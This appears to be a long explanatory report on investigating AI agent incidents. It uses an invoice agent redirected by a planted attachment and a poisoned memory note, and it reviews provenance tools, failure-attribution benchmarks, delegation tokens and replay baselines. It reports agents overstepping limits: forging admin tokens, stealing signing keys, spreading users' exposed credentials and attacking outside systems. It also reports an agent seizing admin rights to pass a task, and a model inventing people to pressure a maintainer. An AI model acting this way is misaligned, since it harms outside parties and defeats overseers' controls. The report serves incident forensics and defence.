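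Memory also changes between sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, distinguishes persistence, in which the original poisoned entry stays in place, from propagation, in which the agent writes the poison into new or previously harmless entries. If the invoice agent had reworded the note while tidying its memory on Monday, a text search for the original wording would fail. The investigator has to trace each rewrite back to the entry it came from.

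Tracing a harmful action to poisoned memory requires a record of what the memory contained. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes two sessions with identical logs, in which the agent recalls a fact, drafts an email and sends it. In one session, the recalled fact is the poisoned instruction, while in the other it is harmless and the instruction came from the harness. An investigator cannot tell the two sessions apart from a log that lists operations without their content.

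### Dependency explosion

At step 4 of the invoice search, several inputs fed a single model call, and the graph gives them all the same kind of arrow. The resulting growth of the graph is called dependency explosion. On an ordinary computer, it happens when a long-running program has read thousands of files, since anything it writes might depend on any of them. With a language model, it happens at every step because the model takes in the whole context window, which in a long session may include hundreds of documents and tool results, each with its own history. The graph can show that the attachment was available to the model, but not whether it affected the model's output.

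Researchers who investigate ordinary intrusions have worked on this problem for years. According to *Minos* (2026), early tools followed every reachable link, and later ones gave links different weights or compressed the graph. *SherAgent* (2026) has a language model judge which branches are relevant as the search proceeds. On average it analysed about 136 nodes per investigation and kept 14. This helps an investigator choose between branches, but the branches that meet in a model call still look alike.

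Another line of work, called context traceback, tries to find which passages in the long context of a single model call led to a particular output. *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025) both propose it as a forensic tool for prompt injection. One technique that *TracLLM* builds on removes each passage in turn and measures how much less likely the output becomes. Another gives the model each passage alone and measures how likely the output is.

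Either technique can mislead in the invoice case. If the note and the attachment were each enough to cause the change, removing one would make little difference, so neither would appear to be a cause. If the agent needed both, neither would have much effect alone. An investigator would need to remove each one separately and then both together. The wholesaler may be unable to do this, because the measurements require the model's output probabilities, which a provider may not disclose.

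Anyone with the files can do a simpler check by searching the context window for the new account number. It appears only in the attachment, so the agent must have taken it from there. This shows where the number came from, but not why the agent decided to use it.

### What newer provenance schemes record

The schemes that followed *PROV-AGENT* differ in what their links mean. *Agent libOS* (2026) records a chain from each model call through the tools, approvals and outside services involved, and identifies any missing records. By design, its links show only which record led to which, not what caused the model's choice.

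*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes another system, PCAS, which records dependencies as each step runs. The survey warns that dependency graphs become large and slow to query, and suggests keeping full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. This sounds reasonable, but a company would have to decide carefully which actions are high-risk. The wholesaler would surely have included payments and changes to bank details, but it might well have left out Sunday's note, which looked routine at the time.

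Cai and colleagues try to establish influence as well as connection. Their program, NeuroTaint, reads the logs after a run and looks for three kinds of influence:

- Explicit content: the source's text reappears in the action, perhaps in other words. The program compares meaning as well as wording.
- Implicit control: the source changes what the agent does without leaving any of its text in the action. The program asks whether the action would still occur if the source were absent or neutral.
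- Delayed reuse: the source enters memory and takes effect in a later session.

The account number is explicit content, and the Sunday note would be delayed reuse with implicit control, because none of its text appears in the tool call. On 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect), while FIDES, an earlier system, scored 0.522. Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios themselves around these three kinds of influence, which probably favours NeuroTaint.

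*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false memory entry can cause an agent's action without justifying it. The wholesaler's package should therefore record what influenced the agent's change separately from what, if anything, justified it. The repair depends on the influence, while the question of fault depends partly on the justification. The paper's review of 71 works found no benchmark that tests a complete chain of provenance, and few systems that report protecting their traces against tampering.

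### Telling rival causes apart

The walkback produces a list of possible causes. The investigator then looks for records that fit one cause but not another. The table pairs each common cause with another that is easily mistaken for it.

| Possible cause | Similar-looking rival | Record that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Ordinary model error, such as misreading an honest invoice | The original attachment, including any hidden text |
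| Poisoned memory or retrieval | Prompt injection in the current run | The memory or passages that the harness loaded, and the transcript of the run that wrote them |
| Model change | Ordinary model error | The model version at each step, and how the agent handled similar invoices before and after the change |
| Excess permission | Ambiguous instruction | The permission settings next to the system prompt, to see whether the agent could do things its instructions ruled out |
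| Ambiguous instruction | Prompt injection | The system prompt in force, to see whether it could reasonably cover the action without the planted text |
| Ordinary model error | Poisoned retrieval | The source document, to see whether it was wrong or the model misread it |

For a pair that the table does not list, investigators can start with the records in both rows. OpenClaw keeps several of these records. Gruber and Hilgert found that its transcripts record a mid-session model switch as a separate event. Its runtime logs, if they still exist, also list the tools available to the model, usually just after a run starts. This list can reveal a tool that someone has since removed.

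At the wholesaler, the provider's usage record shows the same model version for the past month, which makes a model change unlikely. The original attachment contains planted instructions, so a simple misreading is unlikely too. The system prompt includes an instruction to keep supplier records up to date but does not mention bank details, so the instruction was ambiguous. The permission settings allowed the change although the written policy required a phone call first. That leaves the attachment and the note as possible triggers, and the vague prompt and loose permissions as conditions that let them work. Investigators could test each trigger by replaying the run without it.

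Whether an investigator can test a suspected cause depends on what they can access. In the example of the financial advice firm, Dehghantanha and Homayoun also consider an outside regulator, who sees only the assistant's outputs and has to experiment on a substitute model. The regulator's evidence supports much weaker conclusions than the firm's or the provider's. A suspected cause that nobody involved could test should stay on the list, marked as untested.

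### How far the agent acted on its own

Gruber and Hilgert grade each agent action by its origin. The user may have directly requested it, or the agent may have derived it from an ambiguous instruction or started it without being asked. If the records don't show which, the grade is indeterminate.

If a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay a particular bill, the payment is directly instructed. If the agent follows a prompt to keep records up to date by correcting a supplier's phone number, the correction is derived from an ambiguous instruction. Scheduled jobs are harder to grade because they run with no user message just before them, but a person may have set them up weeks earlier. The investigator therefore has to find out who created the schedule. In a subagent's transcript, the main agent's instructions appear under the role "user", so a hurried reader could mistake them for a person's.

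The change of account doesn't fit the scale well. An outsider instructed the agent, but the top grade covers only instructions from the user. Calling the change autonomous would suggest that the agent had the idea, and calling it derived from the vague system prompt would leave out the attacker. It seems better to record, for each action, both how closely the agent was following an instruction and whose instruction it was. The wholesaler could then write that the change followed an instruction in an outsider's attachment, if replay or other evidence confirms it.

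### Automated failure attribution

Since 2025, researchers have been trying to automate part of this work. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, a program has to name the responsible agent and the step at which the decisive error occurred.

One benchmark of failed agent runs defines the error at step *t* as decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step, keeping everything before it the same and letting the later steps adjust. If several steps pass this test, the benchmark counts the earliest one. Three experts judged what would have happened by reading the logs, without carrying out the corrections. They spent about 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

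Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to find the error in a log. The model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half that contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred. Later work has improved accuracy considerably, but the results depend heavily on the kind of failure.

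| Method | Failed runs tested | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the original methods (2025) | 184 natural failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeFA (October 2026) | The same 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA | 300 with a planted error | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| RecordRoute (November 2026) | 6,257 with a planted error | – | 90.9% |
| RecordRoute | 218 natural failures from another benchmark, TraceElephant | – | 27.1% |

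*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draw a graph of which steps used the content of earlier ones, mark suspicious steps, and trace where each error came from and what it affected. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, but a second agent overlooked a film in it, so the final answer was five instead of six. DeFA correctly identified the second agent's step as the source of the error. Better models explain only some of the progress. The three original methods found the exact step in 14.7% to 37.5% of runs when Deng and colleagues reran them with 2026 models.

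The film example also shows why links alone are not enough, since the step that retrieved the table and the step that misread it are both on the path to the wrong answer. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks at each handoff whether an agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In the paper's tests, adding the links alone helped only sometimes, but adding the results of these checks improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs.

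*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small program, trained on labelled failures, to rank the steps of a run by their words and word fragments. It then classifies the error from the top-ranked step alone, which worked better than classifying it from the whole run. In tests on planted errors, it correctly identified all three of the agent, the step and the type of error in 77.5% of cases.

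The planted errors come from Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the labels much more trustworthy, because each cause was tested. It also makes the task easier, because each run has one artificial fault in otherwise sound work. The runs are shorter too, with about six records each in RecordRoute's test, against about 27 steps in the natural failures. The results on natural failures are therefore the better guide for an investigator, and even the best methods choose the wrong step in those about half the time or more.

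The tools are still useful for deciding what to read first. On natural failures, the step DeFA identified was within three steps of the labelled one in 71.7% of runs. The tools suit the invoice case less well because they start from a task that visibly failed, whereas the invoice agent processed all three invoices and its run would have looked like a success.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that nobody can tell from reading a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. In their example, a set of safety tests, 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the classified test cases used that route, so the high share of successful attacks doesn't show that such responses are especially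 dangerous. They want claims about causes to rest on an actual rerun with the suspected cause altered, or on a method that has proved accurate against such reruns. This standard is demanding for a company that rents its model, but the company should at least say when a finding is based only on reading the transcript.

### When "root cause" misleads

Suppose that, in replays, the invoice agent changes the account only when both the note and the attachment are present. Removing either would then have saved the money. The Who&When rule would select the agent's step on Sunday because it came first, but this is a scoring convention, so the wholesaler can't use it to judge which fault matters more. If the software had enforced the phone call to the supplier, neither the note nor the attachment would have done any harm. The rule cannot select this missing check because it covers only the agents'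 steps.

If either the note or the attachment was enough on its own to make the agent change the account number, removing only one would not have prevented the wrong payments. The rule would then select the agent's change on Tuesday, because correcting it would still have stopped them. But the wholesaler would not learn from this why the agent made the change, or that the attacker had planted two triggers for it.

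*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that failures in complex tasks often come from several compounding errors, and that annotators usually cannot rerun the corrected version to check their judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where things first went wrong from the step, which can come later, whose correction would have avoided the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled cases that accepts more than one valid explanation of the same failure.

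The term "root cause" is adequate when one fault explains the harm and fixing it would prevent a repeat, as when a single wrong setting sends every payment to the wrong account. In other cases, the package should list the conditions and state for each one whether the harm would have happened without it, what evidence supports that answer, and who could have changed the condition. The wholesaler's list would include at least the attachment, Sunday's note, the vague system prompt and the unenforced phone check. The attacker controlled the attachment and supplied the content of the note, but the wholesaler could have changed the prompt and the phone check at any time before November.

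## How is it established which agent, credential and person acted?

The wholesaler has assumed so far that its invoice agent changed the timber supplier's account number. The supplier database shows only that the change came from "svc-accounts", a service account (a login for software rather than a person). A second agent uses the same account to update suppliers' price lists, and both agents were running on the afternoon of 10 November. The investigator has to show which agent made the change and which people were responsible for it.

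### Six identities behind one action

| Identity | Usual evidence | In the invoice case | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | Run identifier in the harness's records | Run 2217 | Other systems rarely receive the identifier |
| Model version | Model name in the response, provider's usage record | One version for the past month | The name is the provider's own label |
| Harness and configuration | Hashes of the program, settings and system prompt | Settings backup of 2 November | A name can stay the same while the content changes |
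| Credential | Log of the system that accepted it | svc-accounts | The log does not show who held the credential |
| Person who asked | The user's message, or the creator of a schedule | Nobody: an incoming email starts a run | The "user" in a subagent's transcript is another agent |
| Owner who deployed it | Approvals, contracts, list of accounts | The accounts manager approved it, the IT lead installed it | Staff change jobs and nobody updates the list |

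The model version needs its own row because "the model" is often a family of slightly different files. As far as OpenAI's staff knew, they had shut down the research model's family by 23 July. They then found another checkpoint (a saved copy from a different point in training) still in light use, and shut it down on 29 July.

A finding that names only the model leaves out much of what produced the behaviour, because the harness and configuration can matter as much as the model. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task, and found that OpenAI's production harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

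Investigators should also identify software by its hash as well as its name. From 9 July, agents tricked Artifactory into storing their own container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload fetched the false image, but a log that recorded only image names would not have shown which of the two a workload had fetched.

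### Two agents, one service account

The wholesaler's harness gives each run an identifier and its own transcript. At 14:23 UTC on 10 November, run 2217 belonged to the invoice agent and run 2218 to the price-list agent. The database logged the same network address for both because they share a server. That address makes it unlikely that a colleague used the account's password from a laptop. Only the run identifier can show which of the two agents acted, and the harness never sent it to the database.

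The investigator therefore collects the transcript of run 2218 as a new item and compares the two:

1. Run 2217 contains a tool call that changes the account number at 14:23:09, the same second as the database entry.
2. Run 2218 contains no such call. This is weaker evidence, because a transcript can be incomplete.
3. The new account number came from the attachment, which only run 2217 opened. The agents keep separate memory files, so run 2218 had no apparent way to learn the number.

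The third point is the most convincing, but it was available only because one agent, by luck, had not opened the attachment. If both had, the finding would rest on the harness's records and a match in time. The package should record "svc-accounts made the change" as an observation and "run 2217 made the change" as an inference, along with the three points that support it.

Separate accounts would have distinguished the two agents, but not two runs of the same agent. Distinguishing runs requires the harness to send the run identifier with every request and the database to log it.

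### How the chain breaks

OpenAI's test environment had the same weakness on a much larger scale. Each run had its own container, but many runs shared one Artifactory credential, so a login alone could not identify a run. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads. The agents then built their second message board through an endpoint that required no login, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Removing the shared credential was sensible, but it left an investigator with even less evidence of which runs used the new board.

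Borrowed user tokens are worse, because they point to the wrong person. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board wanted a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials. The next day, an agent called 38148c found credentials that real users had publicly exposed and posted them for others to use. Wijk and colleagues think a third agent, MARB051, had given 38148c the task, because 38148c's reasoning mentions reporting back to "MARB". A request made with one of those tokens would look like the customer's own activity, although the customer had no part in it and several agents had helped bring it about.

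Network addresses were similarly misleading. The attack ran through the Modal customer's sandbox, and on 12 July agents used a stolen key to add that sandbox to Hugging Face's private network. Hugging Face needed the sandbox's logs to see who was behind the traffic.

A token can have a valid signature even if nobody approved the rights it grants. On 26 June an agent used the shared credential to obtain a genuine refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The agent submitted the refresh token together with a forged administrator token whose signature was invalid. Artifactory had a flaw that made it return a new token with administrator rights and a valid signature. An investigator who checked that signature would correctly conclude that Artifactory had issued the token, but nobody had approved the administrator rights.

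On 13 July agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign tokens, and could then make administrator tokens. On 19 July agents running a different internal model found the key material, along with code for forging tokens, that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache anyone could read. They used the key material to make another administrator token. After such a theft, a valid signature proves only that someone had the key. If the server keeps a list of the tokens it has issued, a token missing from the list is probably forged. That check would not catch the token of 26 June, which Artifactory did issue, so the investigator also has to look for an approval.

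Agents can also delegate work without using any credential. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen runs had received assignments traced to one coordinating agent. These assignments were only messages on the board, where agents posted under names they chose themselves. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action on its behalf.

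The agents responded by signing their messages. By the end of that day, 19 had published public keys for checking their signatures, and they had signed 429 messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but nothing tied the key to a particular run. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent, and became more confident only when they had enough transcripts to trace almost any message to its writer.

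### Recording delegation in a token

A better record would accompany the request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines such a record for OAuth, the common system that gives a program limited access to an account without the user's password. An access token contains statements called claims. The subject claim, "sub", identifies the person or system whose authority the token represents, and the actor claim, "act", identifies whoever is using that authority.

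Suppose the accounts manager asks the invoice agent to correct a supplier's record:

1. The manager signs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a token for the manager.
2. The agent obtains a separate token that proves its own identity.
3. The harness sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for a new one that works only at the supplier database.
4. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for this manager. It then issues a short-lived token with the manager as subject and the agent as actor.
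5. The database checks the new token, makes the change and logs both names.
6. If the agent passes the task to a subagent, the subagent makes another exchange, and the server nests the earlier actor inside the new one.

After step 6, the main claims might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "accounts-manager",
  "aud": "supplier-database",
  "act": {
    "sub": "record-helper",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
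  }
}
```

The outer actor is making the current request, and the inner actor came before it. Under RFC 8693, earlier actors are informational only, and a service must not use them to decide whether to allow a request. An investigator can still use them if the database logs the whole claim and not just the subject.

The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token contains only the manager's identity, so the database logs the manager as having made the change. A company that wants its records to show that the agent acted has to choose delegation instead.

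For step 2, the agent needs a workload identity, which identifies a running program. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identities, gives each program a name such as "spiffe://wholesaler.example/invoice-agent". Software on the server checks properties of the program, such as which container it runs in, before issuing a short-lived certificate for that name. This removes the need for a stored password that two agents might share. But if one harness process runs both agents, they will usually get the same identity, and again only the run identifier distinguishes them.

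In the invoice case, even perfect delegation records would not have identified the most important party, the outsider who wrote the planted instructions, because that person never held a token and would not appear in the delegation chain. Nobody asked the agent to change the account, so the token's subject would have been the agent itself or the accounts department. The token can establish under whose authority the agent acted, but investigators need the transcript and the causal graph to show whose instructions it followed.

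Standards work on agent identity is still at an early stage. In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group on workload identity across several systems. *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, a 2025 proposal to the IETF, would have users approve a named agent, so that the resulting token identifies both the user and the agent. It was an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and not a standard.

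The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, concluded in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that existing tools suit simple agents inside one organisation, but that agents are harder to manage when they pass authority to other agents or work across organisations. In February 2026, a centre at NIST asked for comments on a planned project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The wholesaler can use separate accounts and log run identifiers now, because neither requires a new standard.

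### How the two companies connected their investigations

Hugging Face and OpenAI had to link identities across their organisations. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it thought the intruder had used a harness built for security research, but did not know which model. It wrongly suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

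OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only about its own data. Willison gives the date as 16 July, but OpenAI's later written report is the better source. OpenAI found the connection while investigating the alert of 19 July. It discovered a file that agents had stored on another company's platform, and the file led to the account they had been using as a staging area. That account contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. The two investigations matched in three ways.

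| Match | What it suggested | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials already replaced | Both companies were tracking the same theft | Two intruders could have obtained the same credentials |
| OpenAI's Artifactory hostname in Hugging Face's evidence | The activity involved OpenAI's research network | An outsider could have broken into that network |
| The same staging account in both investigations | One group had stored its files there | The account's password had leaked in public, so others could have used it |

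OpenAI describes the first match as making a common incident possible, and the other two as further support. That is about right for the credentials alone, but the three matches together are much stronger evidence, because the alternative explanations would all have to be true at once. The matches still did not show which agents or models had acted. Identifying those required OpenAI's transcripts.

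The companies might have made the connection on 17 July if they had compared technical details then. Hugging Face's disclosure listed no hostnames or accounts, and neither company has published when Hugging Face first noticed OpenAI's hostname. Exchanging such details privately would take little effort the next time a large customer asks whether an intrusion has affected it.

### Dividing the attack between two models

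Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the roughly 700 agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model and about 5%, or roughly 35 agents, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages don't measure how much of the activity or damage each model accounted for.

The 35 or so GPT-5.6 agents did some harm. OpenAI reports that one ran code on a Hugging Face server, another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows with a stolen credential. But the research model's agents carried out most of the activity, including the main chain of break-ins.

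A rough comparison suggests that the two models also joined the attack at different rates. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agent had used the main board, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 95% and 5% are accurate, about 60% of the research model's agents in this sample joined the attack, compared with about 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This does not prove that the models differ in character, because the percentages are rounded and the GPT-5.6 agents may have been running at quieter times or with smaller budgets.

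OpenAI had launched test runs on several models, but the search that produced the 1,196 transcripts covered only these two, so counting transcripts could not have revealed a third. The completeness check linked 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in the investigators' set. A third model therefore cannot have written much of the board, but its agents could have attacked without posting. For this reason, Wijk and colleagues do not rule out a small contribution from other models.

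They also had to rely on OpenAI to identify the model that produced each transcript. They could not run the research model themselves, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

### Model version attestation

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable link between a behaviour and the exact model version that produced it. With this link, an outsider could check which model acted without having to trust the provider.

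Without that link, someone who tests a model after an incident has to assume that it is the model involved in the incident. In the example of the financial advice firm, the regulator can preserve only transcripts and the version names that others report, and later learns that the provider has updated the model. The old model may have caused the harm even if the updated one behaves well, and any fault found in the updated one may be new. The firm's incident report therefore assigns low confidence to the behaviour that outsiders observed.

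Several partial substitutes exist:

- A customer can save the model name, request identifier and time from every response, and ask the provider to confirm them in writing. This fixes the provider's account early but does not verify it.
- A provider can hash and sign the model's weights. This shows that nobody has changed the preserved copy, but not that this copy answered a particular request.
- Fingerprinting methods can support a claim that one model derives from another. They may not separate two close versions.
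- Some processors can sign a statement about the software they have loaded. This comes closest to attestation, but the provider has to design its service around it.
- A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, can hash the weights and log which copy handled each request. An outsider still has to trust the company's log.

The wholesaler has only the provider's usage record. That is enough in a dispute with an insurer, because the provider has little reason to misreport it. But if the wholesaler blamed the provider for a faulty update, the record would come from the opposing party. The wholesaler could collect some evidence of its own by sending the model a small, fixed set of test questions every day. A sudden shift in the answers would suggest that the model had changed, though it would not identify the new version.

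### Attribution and responsibility

Technical attribution connects an action to a run, a credential and the people who set them up, but it does not determine who deserves blame or who has to pay. The clearest example is the Hugging Face users whose tokens the agents took and used for actions the users knew nothing about. Some of these users may have been careless to leave their tokens in public, but that does not mean they attacked Hugging Face.

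Legal responsibility often depends on facts that identifiers don't record. Criminal laws on computer intrusion commonly require knowledge or intent, and civil claims often depend on whether someone took reasonable care. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended. The evidence on whether the company took enough care lies more in what staff knew and decided after the alert of 27 June than in the tokens. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, before it knew whose agents were involved.

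At the wholesaler, the package can establish which run made the change, who approved the agent and who gave it permission to edit bank details. How the 48,000 euros are divided will depend on the insurance policy, the company's contracts and the law. The investigator should therefore write "approved by" or "installed by" next to a person's name, and leave "responsible for" to whoever decides the claim.

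## How is the agent's behaviour compared with a baseline?

The wholesaler knows that run 2217 of its invoice agent changed the timber supplier's account number, and it suspects that the attachment, Sunday's memory note or both caused the change. To test this, the investigator compares the run with a baseline, which is a record of normal or permitted behaviour. In the 90 days up to 7 November, the agent changed suppliers' bank details 12 times. Each time, a clerk had phoned the supplier first and noted the answer, but nobody phoned on 10 November.

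The change was therefore unusual for this agent. The insurer may also want to know whether other agents would have made the same change, or whether this agent would have made it without the attachment, and answering those questions requires different baselines.

| Baseline | What it can show | In the invoice case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own history | Whether the conduct was new | 12 earlier changes, all confirmed | Few comparable cases, and possibly an earlier attack among them |
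| Permitted scope | Whether the agent broke a rule | The software allowed the change, the written policy did not | The rules may be vague |
| Similar agents | Whether other models or harnesses do the same | Another model given the same email | They may differ in skill as well as restraint |
| Earlier model versions | Whether an update brought the conduct with it | One version for the past month | The provider may have withdrawn the old version |
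| Replays with one element changed | Whether that element made a difference | 20 runs with the attachment and 20 without | The replay may not match the original run |

The simplest baseline is the agent's permitted scope, if someone wrote it down. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope, so an investigator could not point to an instruction that the models had violated.

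### History, drift and contaminated baselines

Twelve confirmed changes don't establish that the agent reliably asks for confirmation. An agent that skipped confirmation in a quarter of all cases would still have a run of 12 without a lapse about 3% of the time. If clerks started all 12 changes, the history also doesn't show what the agent does when a stranger asks for one.

The agent may also have changed during the 90 days. Drift is a gradual change in behaviour, which can come from a new model version, edits to the prompt or a growing memory file. The provider's record shows one model version for the past month only, so the agent may have run on a different model for most of the 90 days. The investigator can compare the three months, but with about four changes in each, only a very large shift would be visible.

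OpenAI had far more data when it looked for drift after the Hugging Face incident. It searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs for the kinds of misconduct it now knew about. In one of the training runs behind the internal research model, agents probed infrastructure outside their task more often over time. One agent, for example, had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but its tools couldn't do this. It found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. The training system rewarded this, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

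The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A baseline that only counted messages would not have shown this increase.

Searching old records with today's methods is sensible, because a search that improved midway through training could create an apparent rise in the behaviour. However, OpenAI's chart of infrastructure probing covers only part of one training run. The review also relied heavily on reasoning text, so some of the rise could come from models writing more openly about what they were doing.

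A baseline is contaminated if it includes the misconduct it is supposed to reveal. The first message between OpenAI's agents was a request for a missing protein file on 12 May. Anyone who used June as the baseline for July would therefore have treated message boards as normal behaviour. The wholesaler's 90-day baseline ends on 7 November because the attacker's first known email arrived the next day. An earlier attack could still be among the 12 changes, so someone should check each one with the supplier, using a phone number from an old contract.

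### Base rates

A base rate is how often something occurs in general, and a striking percentage can mean little without one. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking, has 898 tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of them in OpenAI's evaluations, which is 22% of the total. Yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

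```
(93% / 198 unsolved tasks) / (7% / 700 solved tasks) ≈ 47
```

This supports OpenAI's view that apparently impossible tasks helped cause agents to join the board. But working time may also have contributed, because agents probably worked longer on tasks they could not solve, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the board more often. Comparing solved and unsolved tasks at equal working time would help separate the two effects.

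The choice of denominator matters just as much. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no case as severe as the four incidents it already knew about, which involved seven runs. Dividing seven by 481 million gives a misleadingly low rate, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed even a possible sign of internet access. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which a model could reach real systems and had a reason to, which Anthropic does not give.

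### Similar agents and earlier versions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models and live internet access, and in 10 runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

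Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other models did so in one of 79 runs (about 1%). A replay comparison is consistent with this. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The exercise alone does not explain what happened, because other models mostly behaved differently in it.

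A model can have a low rate of misbehaviour because it holds back or because it is not capable enough to misbehave. AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined both possibilities in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model had a permitted target but might be tempted to attack an outsider's software project. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and read the reasoning of the models that did not.

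| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning text for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
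| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had an attack rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about obstacles to attacking, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Comparing only the rates would have made the two models look equally safe.

Rankings also depend on the situation. Anthropic gave several models transcripts of its incidents, cut off just before a harmful step, and recorded what each model did next. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time on the Mythos 5 transcript, but almost never on a transcript from an internal research model. A finding such as "a newer model would not have done this" should therefore name the situation tested.

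Released versions are also hard to compare because they usually differ in many ways at once. A developer can make a better comparison by taking a copy saved during training and continuing its training in two different ways. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 to study biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing. It scored the models from 1 (best) to 10 on 12 scenarios, with five runs of each. The median was 6 for the shared starting copy, 4 for the finished Mythos 5, and 2 for a copy that had more training on respecting limits. This is good evidence that the extra training helps, and Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left such training out. A customer like the wholesaler can only ask its provider whether an older version is still available.

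### Replaying the invoice run

To replay a run, an investigator rebuilds the agent's context as it stood just before the decision, gives it to the same model version and lets the model continue. Stand-ins replace the real tools, so a replayed payment moves no money. The output varies between replays, so one replay proves little. A playbook from AI Investigations describes the results as "rates, not facts".

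The wholesaler's investigator runs 20 replays with the attachment and 20 without it. Everything else is the same in both sets, including Sunday's note in the memory file. The agent changes the account in 13 of the replays with the attachment and in none of the replays without it.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a split. Suppose the attachment made no difference. The same 13 replays would then have ended in a change anyway, and it would be luck that all 13 were in the group with the attachment. There are 12,033,222,880 ways to choose 13 replays out of 40, and in 77,520 of them all 13 come from that group. The usual two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, with all 13 in the other group:

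```
p = 2 × C(20,13) / C(40,13)
  = 2 × 77,520 / 12,033,222,880
  ≈ 0.000013
```

A split this extreme would occur by chance about once in 78,000 such experiments, so luck is not a serious explanation.

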